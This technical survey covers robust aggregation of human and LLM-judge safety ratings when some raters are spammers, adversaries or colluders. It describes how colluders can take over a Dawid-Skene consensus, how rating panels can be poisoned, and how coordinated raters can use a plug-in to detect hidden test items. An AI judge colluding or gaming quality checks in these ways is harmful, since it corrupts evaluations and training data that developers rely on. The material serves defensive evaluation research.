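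Larger shares of adversaries can defeat a weighting scheme. Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, simulated 40 ordinary raters with an average accuracy of 60%, five experts with 85%, and up to 40 adversaries with 15%. One of their methods weighted each rater by how often they had agreed with past consensus labels. The weights could not be negative, so the method could not reverse a vote. Once adversaries made up about 30% of the pool, it did worse than an unweighted majority. At these average accuracies, most of the pool's labels are wrong when adversaries exceed 27%, and raters who agree with the consensus can then be more likely to be adversaries.

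Two methods that estimated each rater's probability of being right kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool, although their results varied more from run to run. Both methods had help from experts already identified to the system, which consulted them when a label remained uncertain.

Adversaries may do less harm to a comparison of AI systems than to the labels. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) simulated raters who graded the output of six systems. As the share of adversaries rose from 0% to 40%, the typical error in a system's score grew from 4.5 to 9.2 percentage points under majority vote, and from 3.7 to 5.9 points under Dawid and Skene's model. Ranking accuracy still stayed at or above 98.8% for both methods. Adversaries who treat all systems alike pull high scores down and low scores up, which can leave the order intact. A developer could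 therefore correctly identify the safest of several chatbots but misreport how often it gives harmful answers.

Spammers pose a different problem from adversaries, though some researchers use one name for both. In the 15-category dataset of similar-looking animals, Wullschleger and colleagues replaced every label from up to half the raters with a random one. They call these raters adversarial, but random labels make them spammers. All the models could handle a few spammers. Dawid and Skene's model generally did better than the item-response models when there were few spammers and worse when there were many.

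An analyst who has identified a group of likely adversaries can also limit their combined influence. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a method that combines the suspects' labels into one label per item, using an algorithm such as Dawid and Skene's, and then treats the result as one more rater alongside the honest ones. The final model can reverse that rater's labels if they are usually wrong, and the suspects can no longer outvote the honest raters. Limiting the group's influence matters most when adversaries coordinate. Kurve and colleagues warned that a group submitting the same wrong answers could severely damage methods that have no known answers to check against, but they left such attacks to future work.

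## Colluding raters who follow no model

An analyst can limit the influence of suspected colluders only after identifying them. The methods described so far flag raters whose labels conflict with the rest, but colluding raters agree with one another. The models also assume that each rater behaves the same way on every item, whereas colluders can label most responses correctly and agree on which ones to get wrong.

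### How colluders take over the consensus

Suppose three honest raters are each right on 80% of responses, independently of one another. Two colluders know the right answers. They pick 30% of the responses in advance, both mislabel every one of these, and label the rest correctly. Half of all responses are harmful, as are half of those the colluders pick.

The colluders agree with each other on every response, two honest raters agree on 68%, and an honest rater agrees with a colluder on 62%. Dawid and Skene's model, fitted by EM starting from the majority vote, gives these estimates. The last column covers the 16% of responses on which all three honest raters disagree with the colluders.

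| | Colluders' accuracy | Honest raters' accuracy | Probability that the colluders are right against all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 84% | 78% | 0.39 |
| After two rounds | 88% | 72% | 0.75 |
| After three rounds | 95% | 66% | 0.98 |
| At convergence | 100% | 62% | 1.00 |
| Truth | 70% | 80% | 0.04 |

As with the two copied raters earlier, the model rates the colluders as perfectly accurate because they always agree with each other. Every honest label that contradicts them then counts as an error, which lowers the honest raters' weights further. The consensus is wrong on exactly the 30% of responses that the colluders picked. Majority vote is right on 85% of all responses, and the three honest raters would be right on 90% without the colluders. Labelling more responses would not help, since the agreement rates would stay the same.

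Majority vote can also fail if the colluders label more responses than other raters do. Suppose 40 honest raters who never err label five responses each, so that each of 100 responses gets two honest labels. Three colluders then label all 100 responses wrongly. They are 7% of the raters but supply 60% of the labels, and they win every vote by three to two. In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) proved that whenever colluders like these outnumber error-free honest raters on every item, both majority vote and EM started from the majority vote mislabel every item.

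### Why labels alone cannot identify a reliable minority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, assume only that a fraction *α* of the raters are reliable, where *α* may be well below one half. The other raters can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, and the aim is to find the best items, such as the best tenth of a chatbot's responses.

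If *α* is below one half, no method can do this from the raters' labels alone. Suppose 30% of the raters are reliable and tend to give high ratings to responses 3, 17 and 42. Another 30% can copy the reliable raters' behaviour but all shuffle the responses in the same way, so that they favour responses 8, 25 and 60. These raters agree with one another as often as the reliable raters do and appear to make the same kinds of errors. A third group can use a different shuffle. The data then contain three equally coherent opinions about which responses are good, with no way to tell from the labels which one is true.

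Dawid and Skene's model leaves only two solutions to choose between, one the mirror image of the other. If a fraction *α* of the raters are reliable, colluders can form other groups of the same size, each supporting its own solution, which leaves up to 1/*α* solutions. Assuming that most raters are honest does not help when honest raters are a minority, so the analyst needs some information from outside the crowd.

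### Finding the reliable group with a few trusted ratings

Steinhardt and colleagues get this information by having the analyst rate a small random sample of items. At most 1/*α* separate groups can be as large as the reliable one, so the analyst could in principle find every large group of like-minded raters and keep the one that best matches the analyst's own ratings.

The hard part is finding the groups. If each rater sees only a few of many thousands of items, two raters will rarely have any in common, so the analyst cannot compare them directly. Steinhardt and colleagues instead treat the problem as filling in a table with one row per rater and one column per item. An entry is 1 if the item is among that rater's favourites and 0 if it isn't. If all the reliable raters have the same favourites, their rows in the full table are identical, however few of the entries the analyst has observed.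 A table with many identical rows has low rank, which means that a few basic patterns can generate it.

The algorithm looks for a table *M* that matches the high ratings in the data as well as possible. It maximises the sum of *A*ᵢⱼ*M*ᵢⱼ, where *A*ᵢⱼ is rater *i*'s rating of item *j*, or zero if there is none. Three constraints apply:

- Every entry of *M* lies between 0 and 1.
- No row sums to more than the number of items the analyst wants to select.
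- The nuclear norm of *M* stays below a fixed limit. This norm is the sum of the table's singular values, and limiting it keeps the rank low in a form that a computer can optimise efficiently.

The limit on row sums stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving top marks to half the items when only a tenth are good. The limit on the nuclear norm makes raters share patterns, which averages out their individual errors but also lets colluders affect the reliable raters' rows. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore set this limit loosely enough to leave room for 1/*α* rival groups. With a tighter limit, the colluders' patterns could displace the true one.

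Next, the analyst scores each row by the trusted ratings of its top items, averages the best-scoring fraction *α* of the rows, and rounds the result to a definite set of items. The trusted ratings come after all the others, so the colluders cannot adapt to them.

Let *β* be the share of items the analyst wants to select and *ε* the acceptable loss in average quality. If there are as many raters as items, and each reliable rater's average rating of an item matches the analyst's, the method succeeds with 99% probability when

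- each rater supplies on the order of 1/(*βα*³*ε*⁴) ratings;
- the analyst supplies on the order of log(1/(*αβε*)) / (*βε*²) ratings.

Neither number depends on the size of the dataset. The analyst needs the same number of trusted ratings for ten thousand items as for ten million, because those ratings only have to identify the right group of raters, whose own ratings then cover the remaining items. Each rater's share of the work does grow in proportion if items outnumber raters.

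If the share of reliable raters halves, each rater needs to supply eight times as many ratings. If the acceptable loss halves, each rater needs to supply 16 times as many, and the analyst a little over four times as many. When 30% of raters are reliable, the goal is to select the best tenth of items, and the acceptable loss is 0.1, the formulas give 3.7 million ratings per rater and 5,800 from the analyst, assuming the constants they omit equal one. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number required from each rater could probably be lowered. The number required from the analyst is close to the minimum for any method when reliable raters are scarce.

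The theorem puts conditions only on the reliable raters. Their errors must be independent, so that one rater's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more or less likely. They may differ in harshness, and some items may be harder to rate than others, but on average they must rank items much as the analyst would. Suppose the analyst's ratings are all 0 or 1 and reliable raters match them 60% of the time. The gap between their average ratings of good and bad items is then only 0.2, a fifth of the true gap. This raises the guaranteed loss from *ε* to as much as 6*ε*.

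The method can protect against colluding raters, but not against a bias that all the reliable raters share. If reassuring disclaimers lead all the reliable raters to prefer harmful responses to harmless ones, their average ratings put items in the wrong order. The resulting loss is added to the bound, however many ratings they supply.

### Using covariance to find the honest majority

An analyst who has no trusted ratings can assume instead that most raters are honest. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, start from the formula that links agreement to accuracy and add a term for coordination. On a yes-or-no question, raters with accuracies *a* and *b* agree with probability

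*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + 2*c*.

Here *c* is the covariance between the two raters' chances of error across items. It is zero if either rater has the same accuracy on every item. For the two colluders in the first example, *a* and *b* are both 0.7 and *c* is 0.21, which gives an agreement rate of 0.49 + 0.09 + 0.42 = 1.

Each agreement rate has its own unknown covariance, and the accuracies are also unknown, so the equations have many solutions. Kleindessner and Awasthi narrow them down by assuming that at least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* raters do better than chance and that each of these raters has an accuracy that doesn't vary between items. The covariance between such a rater and anyone else is zero. Two different groups of this size would share at least four raters. The agreement rates among any three of these would determine their accuracies and then everyone else's, so both groups lead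 to the same solution.

The method tolerates 48 colluders among 100 raters and three among ten, but none among five. Kleindessner and Awasthi show that if only half of the raters are honest, there can be two solutions. In each solution, a different half of the raters is accurate and honest, and the other half is inaccurate and coordinated.

To find the solution, the algorithm assumes that three raters are honest, works out everyone's accuracy and covariances from them, and checks whether enough raters have covariances near zero. It then repeats this with other trios. At least one in eight trios is entirely honest, so 35 random trios have a 99% chance of including an honest one. The analyst can then take a weighted vote that leaves out any rater who seems to be coordinating.

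Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that the estimated accuracies approach the true ones as the agreement rates become more precise. However, their bound on the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the error in those rates, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many items.

Varying difficulty would also break the method's main assumption. In the earlier example of plain and misleading responses, honest raters have a covariance of 0.06 with one another because they all do worse on the same responses, so none of them would count as honest.

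### Discarding extreme estimates

Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantees work best when most pairs of raters have many items in common. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) addresses sparser data. Let a rater's skill be 2*a* − 1, where *a* is their accuracy. The product of two honest raters' skills is then twice their agreement rate minus one. An analyst can therefore estimate one honest rater's skill from any other's by dividing the pair's product by the other's skill.

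A colluder can make some of these skill estimates far off. For each rater, Ma and Olshevsky's algorithm therefore collects the estimates from all raters who labeled some of the same items, discards the *F* highest and *F* lowest, and averages the rest. It repeats this process until the skill estimates converge.

In the first example, honest raters have a skill of 0.6 and colluders have a skill of 0.4. If the current estimates are correct, comparing a colluder with each of the three honest raters gives a skill estimate of 0.24/0.6 = 0.4 for that colluder, while comparing it with the other colluder gives 1/0.4 = 2.5. Discarding the extreme values removes the 2.5.

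The algorithm is guaranteed to recover the honest raters' skills if no rater shares items with more than *F* corrupted raters and the network of shared items is well enough connected. Ma and Olshevsky's exact condition for connectedness is that, in any two separate groups of points in the network, some point has at least 2*F* + 1 links to points outside its own group. If this condition fails, colluders in the right positions can isolate part of the crowd.

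When the analyst links raters at random, the share of adversaries that the guarantee covers falls extremely slowly as the crowd grows. For *n* raters it is about 1/(2 log log *n*), which is still 16% when *n* is ten billion.

The consensus can be wrong even when the skill estimates are correct. In the five-rater example, a vote weighted by the true accuracies still counts the colluders' shared opinion twice. When the colluders lie and one honest rater also makes a mistake, their combined weight decides the vote.

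| Method | Labels that are right |
|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 70% |
| Majority vote | 85% |
| Weighted vote with the true accuracies | 85% |
| The same, with the colluders counted as one rater | 90% |

### Grouping raters with a trusted member

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* first identifies the suspects, then treats them as one rater. It assumes that honest raters follow Dawid and Skene's full model. With *K* categories, each honest rater's column in the table of agreement rates is then a combination of the same set of at most *K*² basic patterns. The algorithm removes noise from the table, tries to reconstruct each rater's column from other raters' columns, and groups raters whose columns help to reconstruct one another.

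This produces two groups but does not show which is honest. The analyst can choose the larger group, or the one that contains a rater known to be honest. A single trusted rater could in principle be enough even when most raters are colluding, as long as there are more than *K*² honest raters, which means at least five for a yes-or-no question.

Unlike Kleindessner and Awasthi's method, this one has no theorem giving conditions under which the grouping will be correct. It also assumes that colluders look only at the items and never at the honest raters' labels.

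### Penalising disagreement

Jagabathula and colleagues look for outliers without estimating raters' accuracy. Their method handles yes-or-no questions and assumes that most raters are honest. For each item the raters disagree on, it assigns one unit of penalty to the "yes" side and one to the "no" side. In the simpler version, the raters on each side split their unit equally, so if one rater says "yes" and four say "no", the first receives a full unit and the others receive a quarter each. A rater's score is their average penalty.

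When colluders outnumber honest raters on the items they target, the penalties can make the honest raters look worse. In the case with 43 raters, each colluder receives a penalty of a third of a unit per response, and each honest rater receives half a unit.

A stricter version gives the whole unit of penalty to one rater on each side, choosing raters so that their totals are as even as possible. The 100 units for the honest labels then go to 40 people, who get two or three each, while the 100 units for the false labels go to three colluders, who get 33 or 34 each. For each response, the method picks the label for which the penalized rater has the smaller total, so it recovers all 100 correct labels.

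This works because a small group cannot attack many items without accumulating penalties. Jagabathula and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that *k* colluders can do, whatever their strategy. If honest raters never err and every item has an honest label, the limit is the sum of the 2*k* largest penalties that the honest raters would receive if they were the only raters. Under a further condition on how the work is divided, this limit is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. But when a few honest raters do most of the work, they also collect large penalties, and colluders can be hard to distinguish from them.

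On five real datasets, removing up to ten of the raters with the highest penalties improved the accuracy of six aggregation methods by 9.8% on average. Nobody knew whether those raters had colluded, so the gain shows only that their labels had reduced accuracy.

### Adding colluders until they supply half the labels

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* simulated 60 raters who each labelled a fifth of 5,000 items, using three categories. The colluders gave the same wrong label on half of the items and the correct label on the other half. As the share of colluders rose, the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's model dropped quickly to about 50%, the colluders' own accuracy, as would happen if the model had adopted their labels. Majority vote and Ma and Olshevsky's method lost accuracy more slowly and outperformed Dawid and Skene's model until colluders made up half of the raters.

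The grouping method held up best over this range, whether it relied on an honest majority or on one trusted rater. With a trusted rater, it also did better than the other methods for most of the higher shares of colluders.

In another test, the colluders were harder to detect because they made ordinary, independent mistakes on the items they were not targeting. Dawid and Skene's model withstood these colluders until they made up about 20% of raters, and then became the least accurate method. The grouping method remained accurate overall, but in a test where 30% of raters colluded, it failed to detect them when they mislabelled only a small share of items, and put all the raters in a single group.

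In tests on real datasets, colluders had more influence than their share of the raters suggests, because each one labelled 30% of the items. In the entailment data, this is 240 of the 800 sentence pairs, while the average rater had labelled 49. Colluders therefore supplied half of the labels when they made up 17% of the raters, and 83% when they made up half. Majority vote and Dawid and Skene's model began to lose accuracy after only a few colluders joined. Ma and Olshevsky's method did better than both until about half of the raters were colluding, and the grouping method with a trusted rater did best overall.

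Ma and Olshevsky ran similar tests on 17 datasets, comparing their method with majority vote and 11 others. Once they had corrupted enough raters, their method was the most accurate on all but one dataset, whose ordinary raters seemed unreliable. On several large datasets, it was the only method that still worked when about half the raters were corrupted. With no adversaries, other methods were sometimes better. Across their simulations, the most damaging adversaries were right less than half the time, coordinated closely, and shared items with many other raters.

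All of these colluders followed scripts that the researchers wrote, and none reacted to the method in use. The results therefore show how the methods handle particular kinds of collusion, which may not include the worst.

### Robust averages for panels of LLM judges

Developers who use several LLM judges often average their scores. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. Each judge's score is a list of numbers, one per attribute, such as helpfulness or correctness. Because the geometric median is computed from whole lists, it can give less weight to a judge whose individual numbers look plausible but whose combination is far from everyone else's. If fewer than half of the judges are corrupted, the corrupted judges cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far.

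An average lacks this protection, so if one of three judges reports a score 3,000 points too high, the average rises by 1,000. Acharya and colleagues prove that adding more judges cannot remove this weakness, but the proof relies on scores outside the permitted scale, which a developer can reject. On a scale from 0 to 4, one corrupted judge in three can move the average by at most 1.33 points.

They tested panels of three judges on three datasets of rated chatbot responses. For each response, they replaced each judge's score with a corrupted one with a fixed probability of up to 50%. The results depended on the type of corruption:

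- When corrupted scores were wildly out of range, the typical error on one dataset at a 40% corruption rate was 4,951 for the average and 9.2 for the geometric median. Taking the ordinary median of each attribute worked about as well.
- When each attribute was set at random to the top or bottom of the scale, at a rate of 30%, a panel of small judges had an error of 1.45 with the average and 1.18 with the geometric median.
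- When corrupted scores were all zeros, or the true scores turned upside down, the two methods stayed within about 0.3 of each other.
- With no corruption, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% larger.

Colluding judges would fail on the same responses and give the same wrong scores, but this corruption was applied to each judge independently. At a rate of 30%, two or more of the three judges fail together on 22% of responses. Even when two judges fail together, their random extreme scores match on all five attributes only one time in 32.

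The geometric median can be worse than the average when corrupted judges give matching scores. Suppose a response deserves a 1, and one judge gives it a 1 while two coordinated judges give it a 4. The average is 3, but the geometric median is 4, because two identical scores out of three always determine it. In the tests with zeros and inverted scores, corrupted judges gave matching answers whenever they failed together, and these were the tests in which the geometric median had little or no advantage.

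Acharya and colleagues extend their error bound to correlated judges, meaning judges that tend to be accurate on the same responses. On two datasets, they estimate that a panel of three is equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. They acknowledge that with so few effective judges, the extended bound no longer guarantees a useful probability of success. The natural failures they measured were answers that the software could not read, which averaged 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and reached 33% for the smallest judge. The geometric median works well for failures like these, which affect judges one at a time, but it does not protect against a bias that most of the panel shares.

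### Attackers who know the aggregation rule

An attacker who knows an analyst's method for combining labels can choose a strategy that the method does not detect. Jagabathula and colleagues study the worst case, in which colluders have unlimited computing power and see every honest label before giving their own. If an item has one honest rater and one adversary, and they give opposite labels, no rule can do better than guess which of them is right without other information about them.

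They extend this argument to larger groups. Take the largest set of items whose honest labels all come from the same *k* or fewer raters. They prove that *k* adversaries can put at least half of that set at risk, whatever rule the analyst uses. For example, if one volunteer is the only honest rater of 200 items, a single adversary can cause as many as 100 wrong labels. When every item has the same number of honest labels, the guaranteed damage is proportional to the number of adversaries and inversely proportional to the number of honest labels per item.

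Jagabathula and colleagues consider these adversaries most relevant to public rating sites, where people choose what to rate and can see one another's ratings. A developer can remove both advantages by assigning responses at random and keeping labels private. Spreading the work more evenly among raters also helps, because fewer responses then depend on one or two people.

Attackers who want to change only a few labels are still hard to stop, because they can label nearly everything else correctly. The grouping method missed colluders who mislabelled only a small share of items. The guarantee of Steinhardt and colleagues has a similar gap, since it limits only the average loss of quality. If a developer selects 10,000 responses and accepts an average loss of 0.01, as many as 100 of them could be worthless. That may be tolerable in a benchmark score, but less so in preference data for training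 a model, where an attacker may need only a few poisoned examples.

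## Checking inferred labels against a few trusted ones

A mirror-image solution, a shared bias or a group of colluders can leave several possible sets of true labels that fit the ratings equally well. An evaluator can use trusted labels to choose between them, because trusted labels come from outside the crowd. These labels are expensive, since an expert may have to test a set of instructions or look up a law, so the evaluator needs to know how few are enough and which items the expert should label.

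### What a random sample can settle

Very few trusted labels are needed to choose between mirror-image solutions. In the earlier example, the labels from A, B and C fitted a harm rate of either 20% or 80%. A response that only C called harmless had a 0.11 probability of being harmful under the first solution and 0.89 under the second. If an expert finds one such response harmless, the odds in favour of the first solution increase eightfold. Three such checks with the same result increase them nearly 500-fold.

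To expose a bias that all the raters share, an expert has to check responses that they labeled unanimously. Three explanations fitted three raters' labels on 1,000 responses equally well, but under these explanations 98%, 85% or 69% of the unanimous labels were right. An expert who checks 50 unanimous responses picked at random should find about 1, 8 or 16 mistakes, depending on which explanation is correct. A developer who sends experts only the responses that raters disagree on will never find an error that all the raters share.

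Suppose raters are unanimous on 7,000 of 10,000 responses, and the developer wants to know what share of those labels is wrong. At 95% confidence, the number of trusted labels needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*) / *m*²,

where *e* is the error rate and *m* the margin. The developer has to guess *e* first. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the MNLI items on which they all agreed, so 10% is a reasonable guess. A margin of three percentage points then takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009 = 384 trusted labels. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The size of the dataset hardly matters, as long as the sample is a small part of it. If the expert finds no mistakes at all, 299 labels are enough to put the error rate below 1%.

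When harm is rare, even a small error rate matters. If raters unanimously call 9,000 responses harmless and 2% of those labels are wrong, they have missed 180 harmful responses, possibly more than they found. Estimating that 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 trusted labels from the "harmless" group alone. The expert's mistakes also affect the estimate, so if the expert mislabels 3% of responses, a perfect consensus will appear wrong 3% of the time.

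### Testing for correlated errors

With four or more raters, an analyst can test for some kinds of shared error before collecting any trusted labels. Suppose each rater's accuracy is the same on harmful and harmless responses. If the raters err independently, then 2 × agreement − 1 for any pair equals the product of the two raters' values of 2 × accuracy − 1. For raters A, B, C and D, multiplying the pair figure for A and B by the one for C and D therefore gives the same result as multiplying the figure for A and C by the one for B and D.

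In the earlier example, disclaimers misled A and B while jargon misled C and D. A and B agree on 80.6% of responses, as do C and D, but every other pair agrees on 70.8%. The product for AB and CD is therefore 0.612² = 0.37, while the product for AC and BD is 0.416² = 0.17. With 1,000 responses, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. However, the test would not detect a cue that misled all four raters equally, because every pair would agree more often and the products would still match.

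Trusted labels close this gap by letting the analyst correlate the raters' errors directly. The analyst should do this separately for harmful and harmless responses, since raters who all have lower sensitivity than specificity would otherwise seem to share errors. In the first disclaimer example, A and B catch the same 8 of the 20 harmful responses. If their errors were independent, the chance of this match would be 1 in 125,970. Smaller correlations take more data to detect, because even with 100 truly harmful responses, the measured correlation between two independent raters' errors is typically about 0.1 away from zero.

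A correlation found this way may still come from difficult items. One way to check is to shuffle errors among items of similar difficulty, as Kohli does. Another is to fit a model with difficulty terms and correlate its residuals, the differences between the actual ratings and those the model predicts.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used residuals to look for errors that a single judge repeats. Twelve LLM judges marked student essays, 977 of which received five sub-scores each. A many-facet Rasch model accounted for essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty. If a judge lets an overall impression influence every sub-score, that judge's residuals will correlate across sub-scores. The average correlation was 0.26. In a separate test on six cheaper judges, asking for each sub-score in its own call reduced the typical correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Correlating residuals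 between judges would test for errors they share.

Residual correlations depend heavily on the model used to calculate them. For the same trained human raters, Sunkavalli got values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to people alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it was fitted to both people and LLM judges. An analyst should therefore compare the observed correlations with those in data simulated from the fitted model, not just with zero.

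### Calibrating a panel

Trusted labels can also correct consensus probabilities. The analyst fits a curve that turns each stated probability *p* into the frequency with which such labels prove right. One flexible choice is beta calibration:

corrected *p* = logit⁻¹[*a* log *p* + *b* log(1 − *p*) + *c*].

Setting *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and *c* = 0 leaves *p* unchanged. Keeping *c* = 0 but setting *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5 halves every log-odds. Other values can correct confident "harmful" labels more strongly than confident "harmless" ones.

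In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) asked whether a developer with such labels should keep all the judges or only the most accurate. In theory, if the analyst knows the judges' error rates, an extra judge cannot make the probabilities worse. In the earlier example, where C is 90% accurate and A and B are each 60% accurate, adding A and B to C never changes the consensus label, but it shows which of C's labels are more likely to be right. This lowers the log loss (the average of −log of the probability given to the correct answer) from 0.325 to 0.311.

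Li tested this on four benchmarks in which judges pick the better of two responses. In each of 100 random splits, Li used half of the pairs to rank the judges, weight them and fit the curve, and the other half to measure log loss.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | Log loss, all judges | Log loss, best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
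| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel also beat the best three judges on every benchmark and the best ten on all but LLMBar. On JudgeBench, it beat a panel with one judge from each of nine model families.

These losses are suspiciously small. On JudgeBench, calibration raised the accuracy of majority vote from 70% to 100%, although the calibration curve's only input was the share of votes. This would be very unlikely if the correct response came first in about half of the pairs. But if the correct response was in the same position in nearly every pair, the curve could learn that position and ignore the judges. If that happened, the table is poor evidence for keeping weak judges. Without the curve, keeping only the best five judges raised accuracy from 73.9% to 79.3% on JudgeBench and from 93.6% to 95.9% on RewardBench, which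 favours dropping weak judges. A developer can avoid the problem by randomising which response comes first before fitting the curve.

### How many trusted labels judges can save

Judges can label thousands of responses cheaply, so developers want to use them to reduce the number of trusted labels they need. Suppose a judge passes 88% of 10,000 responses as harmless. On a random sample of 400 of them, the judge passes 87% and experts pass 81%. The judge is six points too lenient on the sample, so subtracting six points from 88% gives a corrected estimate of 82%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes.

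The precision of an estimate that combines a judge's labels with trusted ones depends on the correlation *ρ* between the two. With unlimited judge labels and the best weighting of the two sources, the number of trusted labels needed for a given precision is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*². A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces that number by only a quarter.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. For example, suppose a model answers 10% of questions wrongly, and a judge is wrong about 10% of the model's answers. In the best case, the judge flags every wrong answer and errs only by flagging correct ones. It flags 20% of the answers, half of them wrongly. This gives *ρ*² = 0.44,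 which reduces the number of trusted labels needed from 1,000 to 556.

The proof assumes that the judge and the trusted source both give yes-or-no scores, that the trusted items are a random sample, and that the estimator is unbiased. A slightly weaker result holds for judges who give graded scores. Dorner and colleagues note that the scores can come from any cheap source, including crowd workers, so the same limit applies to a panel's consensus label. In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversation, using a judge rarely reduced the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

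By the same arithmetic, judges in safety evaluations save the smallest share of trusted labels when harm is rare. If 20% of a chatbot's responses are harmful, a judge with 95% accuracy can save up to 75% of the trusted labels. If 1% are harmful, the same judge can save at most 16%, because false alarms far outnumber harmful responses.

Without trusted labels, even an accurate judge can mislead. A judge that agrees with experts on 90% of responses can still overstate or understate a model's score by 10 points. Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can exactly reverse a ranking. This can happen on yes-or-no questions when every model answers correctly wherever the judge would, and also on some questions the judge would get wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

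### Hidden test items

A developer can also use trusted labels to test raters, by mixing items with known answers, called gold questions or hidden test items, in with the ordinary ones. *Benchmarking Soundtrack Recommendation Systems with SRBench* (2013) describes a project that included one such trap question for every five regular ones, and rejected raters who had answered at least 100 questions but got fewer than 65% of the traps right. With 20 yes-or-no traps, this rule rejects 87% of raters who guess and 3% of independent raters who are right 80% of the time. It also rejects 23% of those who are right 70% of the time, whose labels would still be useful.

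*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes checking raters with preference questions whose answers are highly certain. A rater who fails these is probably not paying attention. But an adversary who lies only on hard items will pass, and so will a rater with a bias that easy items don't trigger. For example, a developer who suspects that disclaimers mislead raters needs hidden test items that contain disclaimers.

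Reusing hidden items makes them recognisable. Checco, Bates and Demartini pointed out in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) that the set of hidden items is necessarily small, so raters who compare notes can identify it. Suppose 300 raters each label 100 of 10,000 responses, with three raters per response, and each also answers 20 hidden items drawn from a pool of 50. Two raters then have about eight hidden items in common but, on average, fewer than one ordinary response. They can assume that almost any item they have both seen is a hidden one, answer those items carefully, and label the rest however they like.

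*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), by the same researchers, describes a browser plug-in and a shared server that would let coordinated raters recognise hidden trusted items automatically. The researchers tested the detection on data from a commercial platform, and the attack still worked under several ways of randomising the questions. In their experiments, raters who used the system spent more time on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, so the quality of their work rose.

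A developer can defend against this by using a larger pool of gold questions and retiring each one after a few uses. To make this affordable, some projects generate gold questions by program, altering items with known answers so that the correct answer changes. Checco and colleagues found that their attack still worked against such questions. A developer could also give some ordinary responses to many raters, so that raters can no longer identify a test item by its repetition, but this takes extra labels.

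A stronger defence is to have experts check a random sample of responses after the raters have finished, an alternative mentioned in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). Raters then have no planted items to recognise. Colluders also cannot adapt to the checks, which is why Steinhardt and colleagues collect their trusted ratings last. Some projects instead make the test items visible and give raters feedback. The 2021 paper reports that when raters choose how much effort to make, testing both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality better than either alone, and that warnings and bonuses helped further. Visible tests motivate honest raters, but colluders can also see which items are tests.

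LLM judges might recognise test items from their training data. Sunkavalli checked for this by giving judges the first 150 words of essays and comparing the judges' continuations with the real text. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection showed signs of memorisation.

### Finding doubtful verdicts without trusted labels

When experts can review only some of the verdicts, a developer needs to know which are most likely to be wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, rank verdicts by risk using only the judges' behaviour. Their method, SCUR, takes the probability that judge *j* gives to response A being better in pair *i*, under condition *c*, and models its log-odds as

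*a*ⱼ*q*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *δ*_c + *κ*ⱼ_c + error.

Here *q*ᵢ is the panel's shared preference, *a*ⱼ is how strongly judge *j* follows it, and *b*ⱼ is the judge's leaning towards A. The conditions include reversing the order of the two responses or using a stricter rubric. The effect of condition *c* on the whole panel is *δ*_c, and its additional effect on judge *j* is *κ*ⱼ_c.

SCUR treats a verdict as risky if the panel's average preference is close to even, if judges' stated probabilities are uncertain or conflict with predictions from the other judges, or if a change of condition shifts the preference. It ranks each of these signals against other items, as a share between 0 and 1, and combines the three shares:

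risk = 1 − [(1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂)(1 − *z*₃)]^(1/3).

Four of five judges backed one verdict that was wrong. Its shares were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which gives a risk of 0.955.

The table gives the error rate of majority vote on all test items, on the half with the lowest risk and, for comparison, on the half where Dawid and Skene's model was most certain.

| Benchmark | Judges | All items | Safest half, Dawid–Skene | Safest half, SCUR |
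|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34% | 22% | 20% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23% | 9% | 6% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37% | 27% | 24% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21% | 20% | 16% |

SCUR can flag unanimous mistakes. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose the response that people had rejected, but the judges' preference was extremely sensitive to the order of the responses. SCUR used only the first two signals on HaluEval and MMLU, which had no alternative conditions such as a different response order.

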